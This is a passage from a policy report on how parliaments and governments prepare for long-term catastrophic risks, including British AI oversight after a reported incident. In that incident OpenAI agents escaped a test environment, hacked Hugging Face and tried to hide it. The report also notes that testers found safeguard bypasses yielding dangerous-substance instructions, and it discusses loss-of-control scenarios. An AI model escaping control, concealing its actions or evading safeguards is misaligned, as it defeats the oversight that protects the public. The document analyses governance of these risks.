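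It is harder to show that the resolutions have changed policy. Anyone can check whether the next report comes out a year before an election. But the May resolution also tells the government to prepare better for the changes that AI will bring, and ministers could describe almost any new programme as compliance. Their answers will appear in the annex on parliament's resolutions in the government's annual report (most recently Statsrådet's *Regeringens årsberättelse 2025*, 2026). In 18 interviews with people from the committee, parliament and the prime minister's office, Koskimaa and Raunio heard that ministries generally think well of the committee's own studies, but they did not try to measure the effect on decisions.

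The Finnish method avoids putting officials in conflict with ministers, because the report belongs to the government and the prime minister presents it. For the same reason, officials cannot use it to publish an option the cabinet dislikes.

### New Zealand's briefings

New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020 required the chief executive of every department to publish a long-term insights briefing at least once every three years, independently of ministers. The McGuinness Institute's *Long-term insights briefings* (2021) called this a "once in a generation opportunity". Each briefing had to describe trends, risks and opportunities that might affect the country in the medium or long term, and provide impartial analysis, including policy options (New Zealand Treasury's *Long-term insights briefings* (2026)). Officials could set out the strengths and weaknesses of each option but did not recommend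 one.

Officials in a New Zealand science ministry could have publicly compared compulsory DNA screening with a voluntary scheme, even if their minister opposed both. The UK's Osmotherly Rules don't encourage officials to go that far.

For each briefing, the department consulted the public on the topic, wrote a draft and consulted again. It gave the finished briefing to its minister, who had to present it to parliament, and a select committee then examined it. The Public Service Commission, which oversees the country's officials, spent a month from 20 August 2021 taking submissions on the topic of its first briefing. The briefing, on public participation in government, came out in June 2022, according to the commission's *Our first long term insights briefing* (2025).

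The commission chose the integrity of the public service as the subject of its second briefing. Its head, Sir Brian Roche, said integrity was under challenge globally and in New Zealand. The commission went through the two rounds of consultation, and Roche and his colleagues appeared before parliament's Governance and Administration Committee in March 2026. RNZ's *The House* (2026), a public radio programme on parliament, reported that members asked why New Zealand had just received its lowest ever score on an international corruption index, although it still ranked fourth in the world. Officials replied that 64% of people trusted the public service, more than in the past.

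Andy Foster, a member from one of the governing parties, then asked whether a bill to replace the 34 departmental briefings with one would remove unnecessary work or weaken the government's foresight. Roche replied, "The government policy is clear, there will be one Long Term Insights Briefing." The law made him independent when he wrote the briefing, but he answered the committee much as a British official would.

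The hearing is only modest evidence that the briefings made legislators think further ahead, because the questions RNZ reported were about a recent ranking and a current bill. Roche said the commission would do this kind of thinking whether or not the law required it. His colleague Hugo Vitalis thought the distinctive parts of the duty were public consultation and parliamentary scrutiny. If they are right, ending the duty saves departments less work than it seems to, and the main loss is that outsiders no longer see the analysis.

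The New Zealand Parliament passed the *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* (2026) in May, and it took effect on 3 June. Only the chief executive of the prime minister's department now has to write a briefing. The briefing must still be independent of ministers, but the first could come as late as May 2029. The chief executive must consult the public on the draft, but no longer on the topic, and must also issue guidance to other departments on long-term thinking. Departments remain responsible for advising their ministers on the long-term implications of policies, but have no duty to publish that advice.

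The main objection in parliament came from its most senior official, David Wilson, the Clerk of the House. He argued that almost every committee had received a briefing in its own field, and that committees would lose this means of long-term scrutiny (RNZ, *MPs hear submissions on Public Service Bill*, 2025). He accepted that the briefings needed better coordination, but thought the prime minister's department could provide it while other departments kept writing them. The Taxpayers' Union also supported keeping several briefings, although it usually campaigns for government to do less. Its *Supplementary Submission on Long-Term Insights Briefings (LTIBs)* proposed that groups of departments write one briefing for each sector. Of the 94 submissions, 68 opposed the bill (New Zealand Parliament, 2025), but most of them were about diversity rules, so the total is weak evidence of opinion on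 the briefings.

There is a reasonable case for a single briefing. Departments naturally choose topics in their own fields, so all 34 could overlook a danger that belongs to none of them, such as several years of failed harvests around the world. The prime minister's department is better placed to cover such a danger. But it will probably cover one subject every three years, and it could have done that without ending the other briefings. Wilson's proposal would have kept the advantages of both at little extra cost.

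### How officials see the worst risks

Regular reports won't help much if officials think the worst risks are too strange to write about. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from companies and civil society groups. The researchers reached some very senior people by asking trusted contacts to suggest others. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered dangers over the next 50 to 100 years, how well present arrangements deal with them and what stands in the way. The researchers then sorted the transcripts into recurring themes.

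Most interviewees doubted that existing arrangements would cope, and several expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, an epidemiologist who had advised governments predicted that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had happened. Interviewees blamed rivalry between states and short-term political incentives, but one former government researcher gave equal weight to lawmakers' lack of time, comparing them to "single parents with three jobs".

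Interviewees were more hopeful about what one person could do, often by choosing the right words. One noted that a health ministry asking for money for "preparedness" will struggle, because finance officials have no standard definition of it and want to know what return to expect. Another thought that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders, and preferred "tail end risk mitigation". A third had helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive so that a significant sum would go to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk, although the member of Congress the aide worked for had little interest in the subject.

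Hardly any interviewees mentioned commissioners for future generations or similar institutions. They put more hope in scientists, companies and funders. The lack of mentions doesn't show that commissioners and similar institutions fail. Nathan and Hyams suggest studying whether policymakers avoid proposing reforms to their own workplaces.

The sixteen interviewees were found through personal contacts and spread across several institutions and two technologies, so they cannot represent officials in general, and the researchers don't claim that they do. Some interviews also took place after Covid-19 had begun, when pandemics no longer seemed remote. The study is most useful as practical advice. A committee will probably learn more by asking how many weeks of food or protective equipment the country has than by asking whether a ministry takes existential risk seriously.

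### When the assessment is secret

Legislators sometimes want a document that ministers would prefer not to publish, as with the British government's assessment of ecosystem collapse. Officials rarely publish assessments of this kind. According to the House of Commons Library briefing *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (Ares, Morter and Bolton, 2026), the government was due to publish this one in October 2025. The Times reported that the prime minister's office had stopped it at the last minute because it seemed too negative. The government published a short document on 20 January 2026, after the environmental think tank Green Alliance made a freedom of information request.

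The assessment uses a reasonable worst-case scenario, which ministers stress is a planning tool and not a prediction. It identifies six ecosystems that matter to British security, among them the Amazon rainforest, the Himalayas and the coral reefs of South East Asia. The government's analysts have high confidence that all six are deteriorating and could collapse, though over different periods. The loss of any one would displace millions of people, make food and water scarcer and increase competition between countries for what remained.

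The Times then claimed to have seen a longer internal version, which mentioned the possibility that tensions between China, India and Pakistan could lead to nuclear war. The Commons Environmental Audit Committee asked for that version before a hearing in June 2026. Ministers replied that they had not withheld information from the committee, but also that they do not comment on media reports about internal analysis, so the committee could not tell how much it was missing.

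The Osmotherly Rules let ministries share secret papers with committees. Secrecy alone is not a sufficient reason to refuse a committee's request. The responsible minister can personally approve the release of a paper marked secret or top secret. Members can then read it in the committee's office, or use numbered copies at a private meeting and hand them back at the end. But this procedure is of little use if the government won't confirm that a paper exists. A cautious minister also has a reason to refuse, because once a ministry hands over a paper, the committee owns it and makes the final decision on publishing it.

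A committee could reduce both problems by asking for less at first. It could request a list of officials' assessments of a danger from the past five years, with the date and length of each. It could then ask that two or three members be allowed to read the most important one and tell the others, in terms agreed with the ministry, whether the public version is a fair summary. Voters, who now have to trust the ministers whose preparations are in question, would have to trust those members instead.

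### Learning together

Legislators can get technical advice from people who don't work for ministers. According to Koskimaa and Raunio, parliaments began setting up offices in the 1970s to study new technologies. The Netherlands has the Rathenau Instituut, which counts at least 22 similar bodies worldwide. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings for members of both Houses. An adviser in such an office can compare policies that a ministry's own scientist would have to leave to the minister. But the adviser probably won't know what the ministry has tested or how much it has stockpiled, so the two kinds of expert are more useful together.

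For a study of AI, the Finnish parliament's committee for the future asked 15 experts to write one short article each, in language a layperson could follow, on subjects from healthcare to deepfakes. Members usually sign the foreword to the committee's reports, which gives them a reason to read them. They can then use the knowledge elsewhere. For example, when the European Commission proposed new laws on AI and digital technology, the parliament's committee on European affairs asked the committee for the future for its opinion, then had the opinion translated and sent it to Brussels.

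Secondments, in which someone works for another organisation for a time, can also spread knowledge. Höyssä spends about a day a week as a researcher at the University of Turku and the rest advising the committee, so she hears about new research early. The Solarium commission borrowed officials from American agencies. An official on loan to a committee knows which documents to ask for and which answers are evasive. But someone who expects to return to a ministry may not want to embarrass it, so a committee should probably keep seconded officials off inquiries into their own department.

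Training and exercises let officials and legislators examine a plan without arguing about whose policy it is. Eleanor Parker, who runs training at the UK Resilience Academy, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that students start with a risk, trace its consequences to what people would need, and then ask who could provide it (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). If several harvests failed, for example, they might go from shortages to high prices, then to families who can't afford food, and finally to the staff and warehouses needed to feed them. Parker thought this was more useful than focusing on a single danger such as pandemic influenza.

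In an emergency, legislators might have to pass emergency powers or approve a large budget within days. A joint exercise with officials could let them practise those decisions using the information that officials would actually have. An official can also admit during an exercise that a plan has failed without criticising the minister. Legislators could follow up the failure at a later hearing, provided the organisers had agreed beforehand what legislators could repeat in public.

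### One hearing on a long-term risk

A committee can fit most of this into an ordinary inquiry. The steps below use an engineered pandemic as an example and follow British rules, but other parliaments could adapt them.

1. About two months ahead, ask the lead department for its planning scenario, the findings of its latest exercise and a list of relevant papers that it considers secret. Start negotiating access to those papers at once.
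2. Ask for officials from every ministry that would have to act, and question them together. In this case they would come from the Home Office, the health department and the science ministry. If they appear separately, each can say that the problem belongs to one of the others.
3. Hear auditors and independent scientists first. They can say things that officials can't. At the Lords hearing, Sian Jones of the National Audit Office said that government was generally much better at responding to emergencies than preparing for them. Her office also has direct access to ministries' records.
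4. Ask the officials questions that they are free to answer:
   - Which scenario do you plan for, and which worse ones did you set aside?
   - What would the country need in the first month, and how much of it do you have today?
   - What must other ministries do beforehand, and have they agreed to do it?
   - Which problems from the last exercise have you still not fixed?
   - How much did you spend last year on prevention, and how much on preparing to respond?
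   - What reasons has the government given for not requiring companies to screen DNA orders?
5. Arrange a private session in advance for questions about attackers and weaknesses. An official who gets such a question in public can explain that the answer is confidential, but may not propose that the committee continue in private.
6. Question the ministers last, because only they can defend the choice between policies. If the home secretary and the science secretary disagree about screening, invite both. Ask which of them has the authority to decide, and by what date they will.
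7. Make a few recommendations, each naming a ministry, an action and a deadline. "Improve biosecurity" is too vague to check, whereas "publish a draft screening rule by 1 December" isn't.
8. Set the date of the follow-up hearing when the report comes out. British ministries should take more than six months to reply only in exceptional circumstances, so after a report published on 1 March the committee could recall the same officials in September and ask them the same questions. A temporary committee will have closed by then, so it should get a permanent one to agree to hold that hearing before it publishes its report.

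## Applying the arrangements to advanced AI

Advanced AI puts an unusual strain on a government's arrangements for long-term risks. The technology changes within months, companies in other countries build most of the leading models, and the dangers range from AI-assisted cyber attacks, which have already begun, to systems that people can no longer control. By late 2026 Britain had a respected institute for testing AI models, a minister for AI who attended cabinet, and a prime minister who had taken up the subject himself. But nobody in the government had a specific legal power to inspect a new model or stop its release.

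### AI on the official lists

British officials treat AI mainly as a chronic risk. The AI entry in the UK Government's July 2025 analysis concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models available. The four-page entry covers biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and the possibility that AI could help someone design a biological weapon. Its longer-term uncertainties concern employment and an arms race between countries. It briefly mentions that AI could advance faster than safety measures, but does not discuss how people might lose control of a system or what a government would do then.

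The list of sudden risks includes AI as something that makes other dangers worse. Defence Online (2026) reports that officials added seven risks to the register in July, including cyber attacks on data and water infrastructure and police systems, and that AI is making such attacks more sophisticated and more common. Some of the new scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Treating AI as an aggravating factor is sensible when planning for a cyber attack, since a water company has to restore the supply whether or not the attacker used AI. It works less well for a loss of control over an AI system, where the system itself is the source of the emergency.

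In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis didn't commit to including them, but replied that the science department's own AI risk register did. Five months later the government abolished the department. The government's fact sheet on the change doesn't cover the AI register, so outsiders can't tell from it who now keeps the scenarios up to date.

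### From the science department to the prime minister

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for AI policy until July 2026, when Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, divided its work among other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gives the Cabinet Office AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. It also sets up an AI Taskforce in a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. On 30 November Burnham added a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

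A committee chaired by the prime minister is the strongest kind a British government can have, because the chair can overrule any other member. It suits a danger that could involve the Home Office, the Treasury and the armed forces at once. But it depends on the prime minister's time, and a later prime minister could let it lapse.

Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, that the reorganisation was a mistake. The old department could consider AI alongside other new technologies and the government's digital strategy, whereas the AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments. Restructuring can also cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and this department had only just recovered from being set up in 2023. Her case is strongest on the use of AI in public services. For catastrophic risks, the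 old department had the usual weakness of a lead department in that it couldn't give orders to the others.

The new arrangement has a conflict of interest. The taskforce's stated purpose is to drive AI strategy and unlock growth, so the people who would consider delaying a dangerous model are also expected to promote AI. In September the Cabinet Office appointed Jade Leung, vice-chair of the AI Security Institute, as the taskforce's security adviser (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, Cabinet Office, 2026). Her role gives safety concerns a hearing, but her advice can still be rejected.

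### What the AI Security Institute can do

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in 2025. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes it as the first state-sponsored organisation in the world to focus on advanced AI safety in the public interest. Its staff test models before and after release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an attacker break into computers or make a chemical weapon.

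Companies decide whether the institute can test their models before release. In 2024 a Commons committee found that it had been unable to test some developers' models, although an agreement at the previous year's AI summit had provided for such testing (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). The institute's access has since improved, at least to some companies' models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch. The peer who had raised the subject said the institute's testers had found ways around the models' safeguards, including weaknesses that might let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The institute could not have delayed the launch even if the company had fixed none of these weaknesses.

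The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies building the most powerful models. According to Rough, the government had not introduced a bill to do this by mid-October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by then.

The institute is not an independent watchdog either, because it sits inside a department that ministers run. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to warn Burnham that AI might outpace people's efforts to supervise and control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. It added that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,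 calls for global action* (2026). Voters learned this because Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, but a prime minister who found the warning inconvenient could have kept it private.

### The Commons inquiry

Parliament's interest grew after an incident in July 2026. During one of OpenAI's internal tests, several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped their test environment and reached the internet. They hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done.

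Several committees were soon working on AI. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), the science committee's chair asked Narayan about the escape. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that many regulators deal with parts of AI but no single body coordinates them. The Business and Trade Committee, which was about to take on science and be renamed, had asked in July to meet the AI Security Institute. The request went unconfirmed for almost two months, according to the committee's letter to the institute's director (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

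The business committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the three panels at its opening hearing on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic appeared first and explained that they had left over safety concerns. Members then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The institute appeared last, with senior officials. Because of this order, the companies had to respond to evidence from people who knew how they worked, and the officials had to respond to evidence from both earlier panels.

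The chair, Liam Byrne, said after the hearing that officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act. Three weeks earlier, Narayan (2026) had written to him that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In the week before the hearing, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

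### The ten gaps and the government's response

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the British framework. The first is that there is no official definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Without one, a regulator could not say when a model is too dangerous to release.

On access, the committee argues that cooperation works only as long as a company wants it to. Cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, that a developer will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about safety. The power to stop is meant for such disagreements, which the company would otherwise settle in its own favour by releasing the model.

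Controls at release would still come too late for some dangers, so the committee also wants safeguards on training and on models that companies use internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. The institute's letter to Burnham concerned another internal use, companies' use of AI to build their next models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a further gap. A government can order a company to switch off its own service, but it cannot recall copies already on other people's computers.

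The government had not formally replied by early December, and its reply is due in January 2027. But Burnham set out his position at the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives the details. The table compares his announcement with five of the gaps.

| Gap | Position in November 2026 | What the prime minister announced |
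|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Companies decide whether to allow tests | An offer of the institute's expertise to companies |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Not compulsory | A principle that independent experts can check developers |
| Incident reporting | Developers decide what to disclose | A principle that developers report incidents quickly |
| Power to stop a release | None | A principle that people can step in when AI goes wrong |
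| Protection for whistleblowers | Too weak, in the committee's view | Nothing |

Burnham wants other countries to agree to these principles during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require serious attacks on essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to be reported to officials within 24 hours. That is different from requiring an AI developer to report that its own system has escaped a test.

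Byrne told the prime minister that the principles echoed his committee's report, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). They do, but principles don't specify who must do what. Byrne also complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Companies would still decide what those experts could see and publish unless a law specified it.

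Britain has good reason to seek an international agreement first, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. It could stop a company from selling a model in Britain, but not from training that model in California. Still, this limit doesn't explain why the institute should have no right to test the models sold in Britain.

### What speed costs

The committee reported 36 days after its opening hearing, though it had been trying to meet the institute since July. The government updates its risk assessments more slowly. Officials can now reassess individual risks at any time, but the government published the public register in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The chronic-risk entry on AI dates from July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack. Ministers have promised a new edition only by the end of this parliament, which could last until 2029. Yet Burnham told MPs that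 the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

The committee's speed limited the depth of its report, which has about 25 pages before the conclusions and gives roughly one of them to the power to stop. The House of Lords committee on resilience, by comparison, took nearly ten months over its inquiry. A bill would have to settle who may use the power to stop, what evidence justifies it, how long a ban can last and how a company can appeal. MPs also cannot test a model themselves, so when a company and its former employees disagree about safety, members can judge how convincing each is but can't check which is right.

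The national risk assessment is slow partly because panels of experts review each department's scores. A committee working in weeks has to rely on its witnesses for that expertise. The committee has not estimated how likely a loss of control is, and it would probably have been unwise to invent a figure.

The business committee can recover some of the lost depth later, because it is keeping the inquiry open and will track what happens to its recommendations. It has also asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety. Unlike the Lords committee, it will still exist when the government replies, so it can call the same officials back. AI changes so quickly that a short report followed by repeated hearings is probably better than one thorough report that is out of date when published.

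### The United States

The American federal government divides the work among more bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and asked it to reach voluntary agreements with developers, so at first it depended on their consent, as its British counterpart did.

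A 2022 US law on global catastrophic risk requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risk from advanced AI. The first assessment came out in 2024 and the next is not due until December 2033, by which time the AI models of 2024 will be largely obsolete.

No single committee of Congress is responsible for all of advanced AI. The Senate's commerce committee and the House of Representatives' science committee oversee the standards agency. The homeland security committees oversee the department that writes the risk assessment, and the armed services committees deal with military AI. Legislators who are worried about AI can therefore raise it in several committees, but their opponents also have several chances to block a bill.

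One cross-party proposal would go further than anything the British government has offered. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in a third department, Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of the most advanced systems would be legally required to take part and supply information on request. Any that released a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day, so the government would have a way to delay a release. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

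### Finland's committee for the future

A committee for the future can prepare legislators for AI long before they consider a bill. Finland's committee had already studied AI before addressing it again in its 2026 reply to the government's report on the future. That reply led to parliament's resolution on preparing for AI.

The practical results are modest so far. The first government annual report that can cover the resolution is due in 2027, the year of the next general election, so a new government may be responsible for keeping the promise. Finland also shares its powers with the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 makes the European Commission responsible for supervising the most capable general-purpose models. The Finnish committee's opinion on the proposed European laws was one of many. The committee's work has helped members understand AI and required ministers to respond, but it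 has not given any Finnish official the power to test or stop a model.

### A body for AI, or one system for all risks

British ministers have mostly argued against a dedicated AI regulator. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the AI Security Institute would gain binding powers, Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, under laws such as those on data protection and equality (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Kanishka Narayan repeated the argument in April 2026. A medical regulator knows more about a tool for reading scans than an AI regulator would, and it already has powers over the people who use the tool.

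Another argument for a single system is that AI can cause the same kinds of emergency as other threats. If an attacker uses AI to cut off the water supply or design a pathogen, the country needs the same bottled water, hospital beds and DNA screening as it would if the attacker had not used AI. A separate AI authority could end up writing a second set of emergency plans. It might also draw money and attention away from less prominent risks that need them.

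But point-of-use rules do little when the danger arises before anyone uses the product. The OpenAI agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face. In May 2026 an MP raised existential risks from AI and called voluntary commitments insufficient. The minister's reply, recorded by Westminster Brief, began with rules on algorithms at the point of use and a new power over chatbots, neither of which would have applied to the OpenAI agents. Testing an advanced model also takes scarce skills that a flood planner can't learn on a short course. A government that spreads its few specialists across a dozen regulators may leave each with too few.

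Responsibility is probably better divided between the cause and the consequences, with a specialist body testing developers' models and investigating incidents, and the ordinary emergency system planning for the power cuts and outbreaks that might follow. Parliament could leave the testing to the institute and give a separate regulator the power to act on the results. Companies may share less with scientists who can block their products, and the business committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and talent on which the institute's work has depended. As with the Office for Budget Responsibility, Parliament could also provide a legal right to information and a parliamentary veto over who runs the institute.

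If an AI system escaped human control, specialists would have to recognise it and ministers would have to respond within hours. Loss of control therefore needs a place in the assessment of sudden risks, with a named lead department, even though nobody can estimate its likelihood with confidence. The Cabinet Office could write the scenario without a new law and then test it in an exercise. In the exercise, a company could report at night that it cannot shut down one of its systems. This would show which minister expected to take the call and what that minister could order the company to do.

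## Judging whether the arrangements work

These committees, watchdogs and posts are all meant to make the country safer, but their supporters usually report what is easiest to count, such as hearings held or recommendations accepted. A night-time exercise on a runaway AI system would show whether ministers know whom to call, but not whether the country had become safer. The table sets out five levels of success, from the easiest to observe to the hardest.

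| Level of success | A possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Hearings, reports and meetings in a year | A busy committee may have no readers |
| Accepted advice | Share of recommendations the government accepts | Ministers may accept what they already planned, or agree only "in principle" |
| Implementation | Share carried out by a set date, as judged by an outsider | A new post may have no powers, and a later government can undo the work |
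| Changed decisions | A budget, law or plan that differs from what ministers intended before | Nobody can be sure what they would have done otherwise |
| Lower risk | Fewer disasters, or less harm from each | The worst disasters are too rare to count |

Suppose a committee holds a hearing on screening orders for synthetic DNA, the government accepts its advice, and a screening rule takes effect. That is success at the first three levels. But if every company was already checking its orders, the rule has changed nobody's decisions. Even if the rule leads companies to refuse suspicious orders, the risk may not fall, because a determined buyer might find a supplier abroad.

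### Why lower risk is so hard to observe

Healy and Malhotra could estimate how much damage American preparedness spending prevented because storms and floods strike somewhere in the country every year. Pandemics are much rarer. Suppose better preparation halved the annual chance of one, from the 3% in Hancock's briefing to 1.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without a pandemic would rise from

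(1 − 0.03)¹⁰ ≈ 74%

to

(1 − 0.015)¹⁰ ≈ 86%

A decade without a pandemic is therefore only about 1.17 times as likely with preparations that work as with preparations that do nothing. Someone who began such a decade 50% confident that the preparations worked should end it about 54% confident. The evidence would favour the preparations by twenty to one only after about 195 years without a pandemic. An early pandemic wouldn't prove that they had failed, either, since events with a 1.5% chance sometimes happen.

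Preparation may also make a pandemic less deadly without making it less likely. Researchers could then compare deaths with those in an earlier pandemic, but the diseases and the available medicines would differ. No such comparison is possible for human extinction. Anyone judging a government's work on the worst risks therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, mainly exercises, audits and spending.

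### Britain's pandemic exercise

Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, was the largest pandemic simulation in British history. The health department led it with help from the UK Health Security Agency. According to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), every ministry took part, along with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and representatives of public agencies and local emergency planners.

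The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. Participants had to respond to its emergence on 18 September, try to contain it on 9 October and limit its effects on 30 October, according to a later statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). Ministers planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

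The choice of virus improved on the old habit of planning for influenza. Officials also drew on the exercise's first findings when they wrote the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaces the influenza strategy of 2011. But the new strategy is a programme for building up the country's capabilities by 2030. The government states that it is not a plan for responding to a pandemic and does not set out who would do what.

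Few results of the exercise have been published so far. In December 2025 a health minister promised a report "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025). The following month another minister told the Lords that it would come out in winter 2026, after the recovery phase (Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*). Until then, outsiders know much more about how the government organised the exercise than about how well the participants did. The number of people who took part measures only activity. A more useful report would show, for example, how long it took to set up testing, which ministries disagreed about who was in charge, and what has changed since.

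Even a full report on Pegasus would have limits, because the organisers fixed the three main days in advance, three weeks apart, and everyone knew that the subject was a pandemic. RUSI's *What Joint Exercises Assume About How Crises Behave*, an October 2026 article from a British defence think tank, criticises joint military exercises for assuming that crises come one at a time, are easy to recognise and end on schedule. A similar criticism applies to Pegasus, since Covid-19 was hard to recognise at first and a real pandemic could coincide with a cyber attack. The National Resilience Committee likewise found British plans in general largely out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time.

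An exercise is best at exposing particular failures, such as a warehouse key that nobody can find. A smooth exercise is weaker evidence, because the organisers may have chosen an easy scenario. Comparing two exercises is probably most informative, since it shows whether officials have fixed the problems they found in the first. The UK Government's reply to Hallett lists her recommendation to hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. On that timetable, a second exercise would take place by late 2028.

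### Audits and spending

Auditors are well placed to judge the plans because they didn't write them. The National Audit Office's *Risk management in government*, published in November 2026, assesses how well central government bodies manage risks. The office also keeps a public tracker of every recommendation in its reports since April 2019.

An audit is less useful when the plans it checks rest on a wrong assumption. In 2018, an auditor could have checked whether the health department's influenza plans were complete and whether its stocks matched them, but good results on both would have been little evidence that the department was ready for a coronavirus. Auditors can reduce this problem by asking which scenarios officials rejected and why, but they then need scientists to help them judge the answers.

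Spending is the easiest substitute measure to find but also the easiest to misread, because a government could double its spending on masks and still have no way of detecting a new disease early. The new pandemic strategy has about £1 billion of investment in health protection behind it, according to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, a trade news report. Ministers took the subject seriously enough to fund it, but the figure doesn't show how much of the money is new, how much will actually be spent or what it will buy.

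A better measure links money to a stated need. In 2021 a House of Lords committee asked for a spending target based on the capabilities the country needed. The UK Government agreed with the principle of investing in resilience but did not commit to a target (*Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, 2022). Without one, an outsider can see whether spending has risen or fallen but not whether it is enough.

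### What researchers know about committees for the future

The two main studies of committees for the future are by Koskimaa and Raunio, both at Tampere University in Finland. For *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, they emailed a survey to all 192 national legislatures in spring 2020, with a separate version for each chamber where there were two. Only 16% replied, so they also searched every parliament's website, with research assistants translating. In this way they identified the ten bodies described earlier. They then interviewed ten officials and members of parliament with long experience of those bodies, asking how each body began, how it worked and whom it dealt with.

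They also looked at three bodies that had failed: Israel's commissioner, Hungary's ombudsman and Argentina's short-lived commission. They argued from the thirteen cases that the more powerful such a body is, the sooner it ends.

The evidence that powerful bodies fail more often depends heavily on which bodies count as powerful. Only the Israeli and Hungarian offices could delay decisions, and both are among the three of the thirteen bodies that failed. If the failures had fallen at random, they would have included both offices only about 4% of the time. But the committees in Chile, Lithuania and the Philippines all work on bills, and all have survived. If they count as powerful too, chance alone would produce a pattern at least as lopsided about 31% of the time.

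The search may also have missed failures, since a committee that closed years ago is unlikely to answer a survey or have a page on its parliament's website. Koskimaa and Raunio mention one possible example in a footnote. Mexico's Chamber of Deputies set up a special commission on the future in 2004, renewed it in 2006 and later let it lapse. The researchers could find no information about it and left it out. If that commission was weak, as most have been, it counts against their argument. Argentina's commission certainly does, since it was only advisory and closed within months. Koskimaa and Raunio instead attribute its failure to its lack of a firm place in the dealings between government and parliament.

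When the study came out in 2023, the surviving committees in the Philippines, Lithuania and Uruguay had existed for less than five years, so they had not yet lasted as long as Israel's commissioner did.

Several other explanations fit the failures about as well. The Hungarian and Argentine bodies failed after a change of government, and Israel's commissioner lost his chief supporter when Lapid left politics. The Israeli and Hungarian offices also each depended on one person, who was bound to divide opinion, as Koskimaa and Raunio themselves point out. Wales partly tests that last explanation, because it also has a single commissioner, but one with few powers, and the office has survived. That supports the argument about strength, but only weakly, because the same party led the Welsh government throughout the office's first decade.

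Thirteen cases are too few to separate these explanations. A better study would follow every such body from its creation, record its powers, and compare how strong and weak ones fared after each change of government.

### Three routes to influence in Finland

The second study, published in 2024, concerns what a committee achieves while it survives. Koskimaa and Raunio drew on their eighteen Finnish interviews, which ran to more than 22 hours between 2019 and 2021. They proposed three ways in which a committee for the future could influence policy:

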